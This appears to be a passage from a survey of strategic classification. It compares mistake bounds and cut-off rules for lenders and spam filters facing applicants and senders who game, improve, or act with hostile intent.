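Letting people improve can reduce the number of mistakes further. Suppose a lender cannot predict who would repay without the budgeting course, but everybody can take the course and everybody who takes it repays. If there are infinitely many kinds of applicant, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, yet a lender that approves only people who have taken the course makes no mistakes. Ashkezari and Ben-David also define a dimension that gives the exact number of mistakes in every case. It uses trees much like those for strategic senders. A selector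 can force a mistake only where every version within the person's reach could plausibly deserve rejection.

A lender that is wrong about whether changes are real may not see the mistake in its error count. In the lending example, if applicants who raise their scores to 0.5 really become people who repay, cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 both produce no errors. But at 0.6, the lender turns away the tenth of applicants whose scores start between 0.4 and 0.5, although they would have become good borrowers under the lower cut-off. If the changes are cosmetic and the lender assumes they are real, a cut-off of 0.5 approves that same tenth of applicants and they all default.

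People in real populations both game classifiers and improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) models people who can do both, and looks for classifiers that penalise gaming and encourage improvement.

### Hostile and self-interested people in one population

A mail provider may face spammers and newsletters that both want delivery, and a competitor who alters a newsletter so that the filter blocks it. No online guarantee in the literature is stated for a population that mixes hostile and self-interested manipulators. The nearest result, by Ahmadi and colleagues, covers two groups who both want acceptance, where one group can make two edits in a row and the other only one. The learner's mistakes grow with OPT by a factor of min{Δ + 1 + 1/β, Δ² + 2}, where β is the share of people who can make only one edit. With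 Δ = 10 and equal groups, the factor is 13.

However, the proof for oversized graphs extends to a mixed population when the learner knows the graph. Suppose the learner blocks a wanted message that it sees as z. If the sender is self-interested, z is the original, and the learner would have blocked every version within reach. If the manipulator is hostile, any filter that blocks z would also have made an error. In both cases, a filter that blocks z and every other version of z that the learner blocks has made an error, so the learner can safely lower its weight. The argument for spam is unchanged, since hostile and self-interested spammers do the same damage. The bound e(Δ + 2)(ln|H| + OPT) therefore still holds, with OPT now counting the best filter's errors against the mixture.

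The same proof also bounds the effect of other misbehaviour. A sender who is confused, patient or otherwise outside the model can make the learner lower the best filter's weight by mistake, but only once per message, so each such message adds at most e(Δ + 2) to the bound. When Δ is 10, that is about 33 mistakes per message, so the guarantee is still useful with a handful of these senders but worthless if they send 3 per cent of the mail, because the bound then allows a mistake on nearly every message.

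Hostile senders do more harm to the faster randomised method of Hutton and colleagues. In rounds where it accepts everyone, self-interested senders have no reason to edit their messages and so reveal their true features, but a hostile sender may edit anyway. The EXP3 algorithm has regret of order √(T|H| ln|H|) against any sender who responds only to the current filter. For a million messages and 1,000 filters, this is about 83,000, ignoring constants, compared with about 2,600 for the faster method.

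Worst-case guarantees don't depend on the manipulator's motives, and their defenders can argue that only such guarantees hold against unknown people. They can still fail if the manipulator makes larger changes than the model allows. If the builder of a spam filter allows for twenty added words and a spammer adds thirty, the guarantee no longer holds.

Defenders of the game-theoretic view reply that a guarantee is no protection if it is too weak to use. In the lending example, the cut-off of 0.6 guarantees only a worst-case error rate of 20 per cent, and all of those errors are made on borrowers who would have repaid but somehow end up with lower scores. Few lenders need to plan for such borrowers. If a share q of applicants were hostile and the rest wanted loans, the cut-off would err on q × 20 per cent of all applicants, and no other rule could do better. With 5 per cent hostile applicants,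 the error rate would be 1 per cent.

When the two models recommend different rules, the choice depends on how common hostility is and how serious each mistake is. With the bell-shaped scores from the section on accuracy, the best cut-off is 0.5 if applicants are self-interested and 0 if they are hostile. A lender choosing between these two cut-offs should use 0.5 unless more than about 58 per cent of applicants are hostile. In the image tests of Ehrenberg and colleagues, a defender had to be much surer of the attacker's aim than this lender does before giving up worst-case training.
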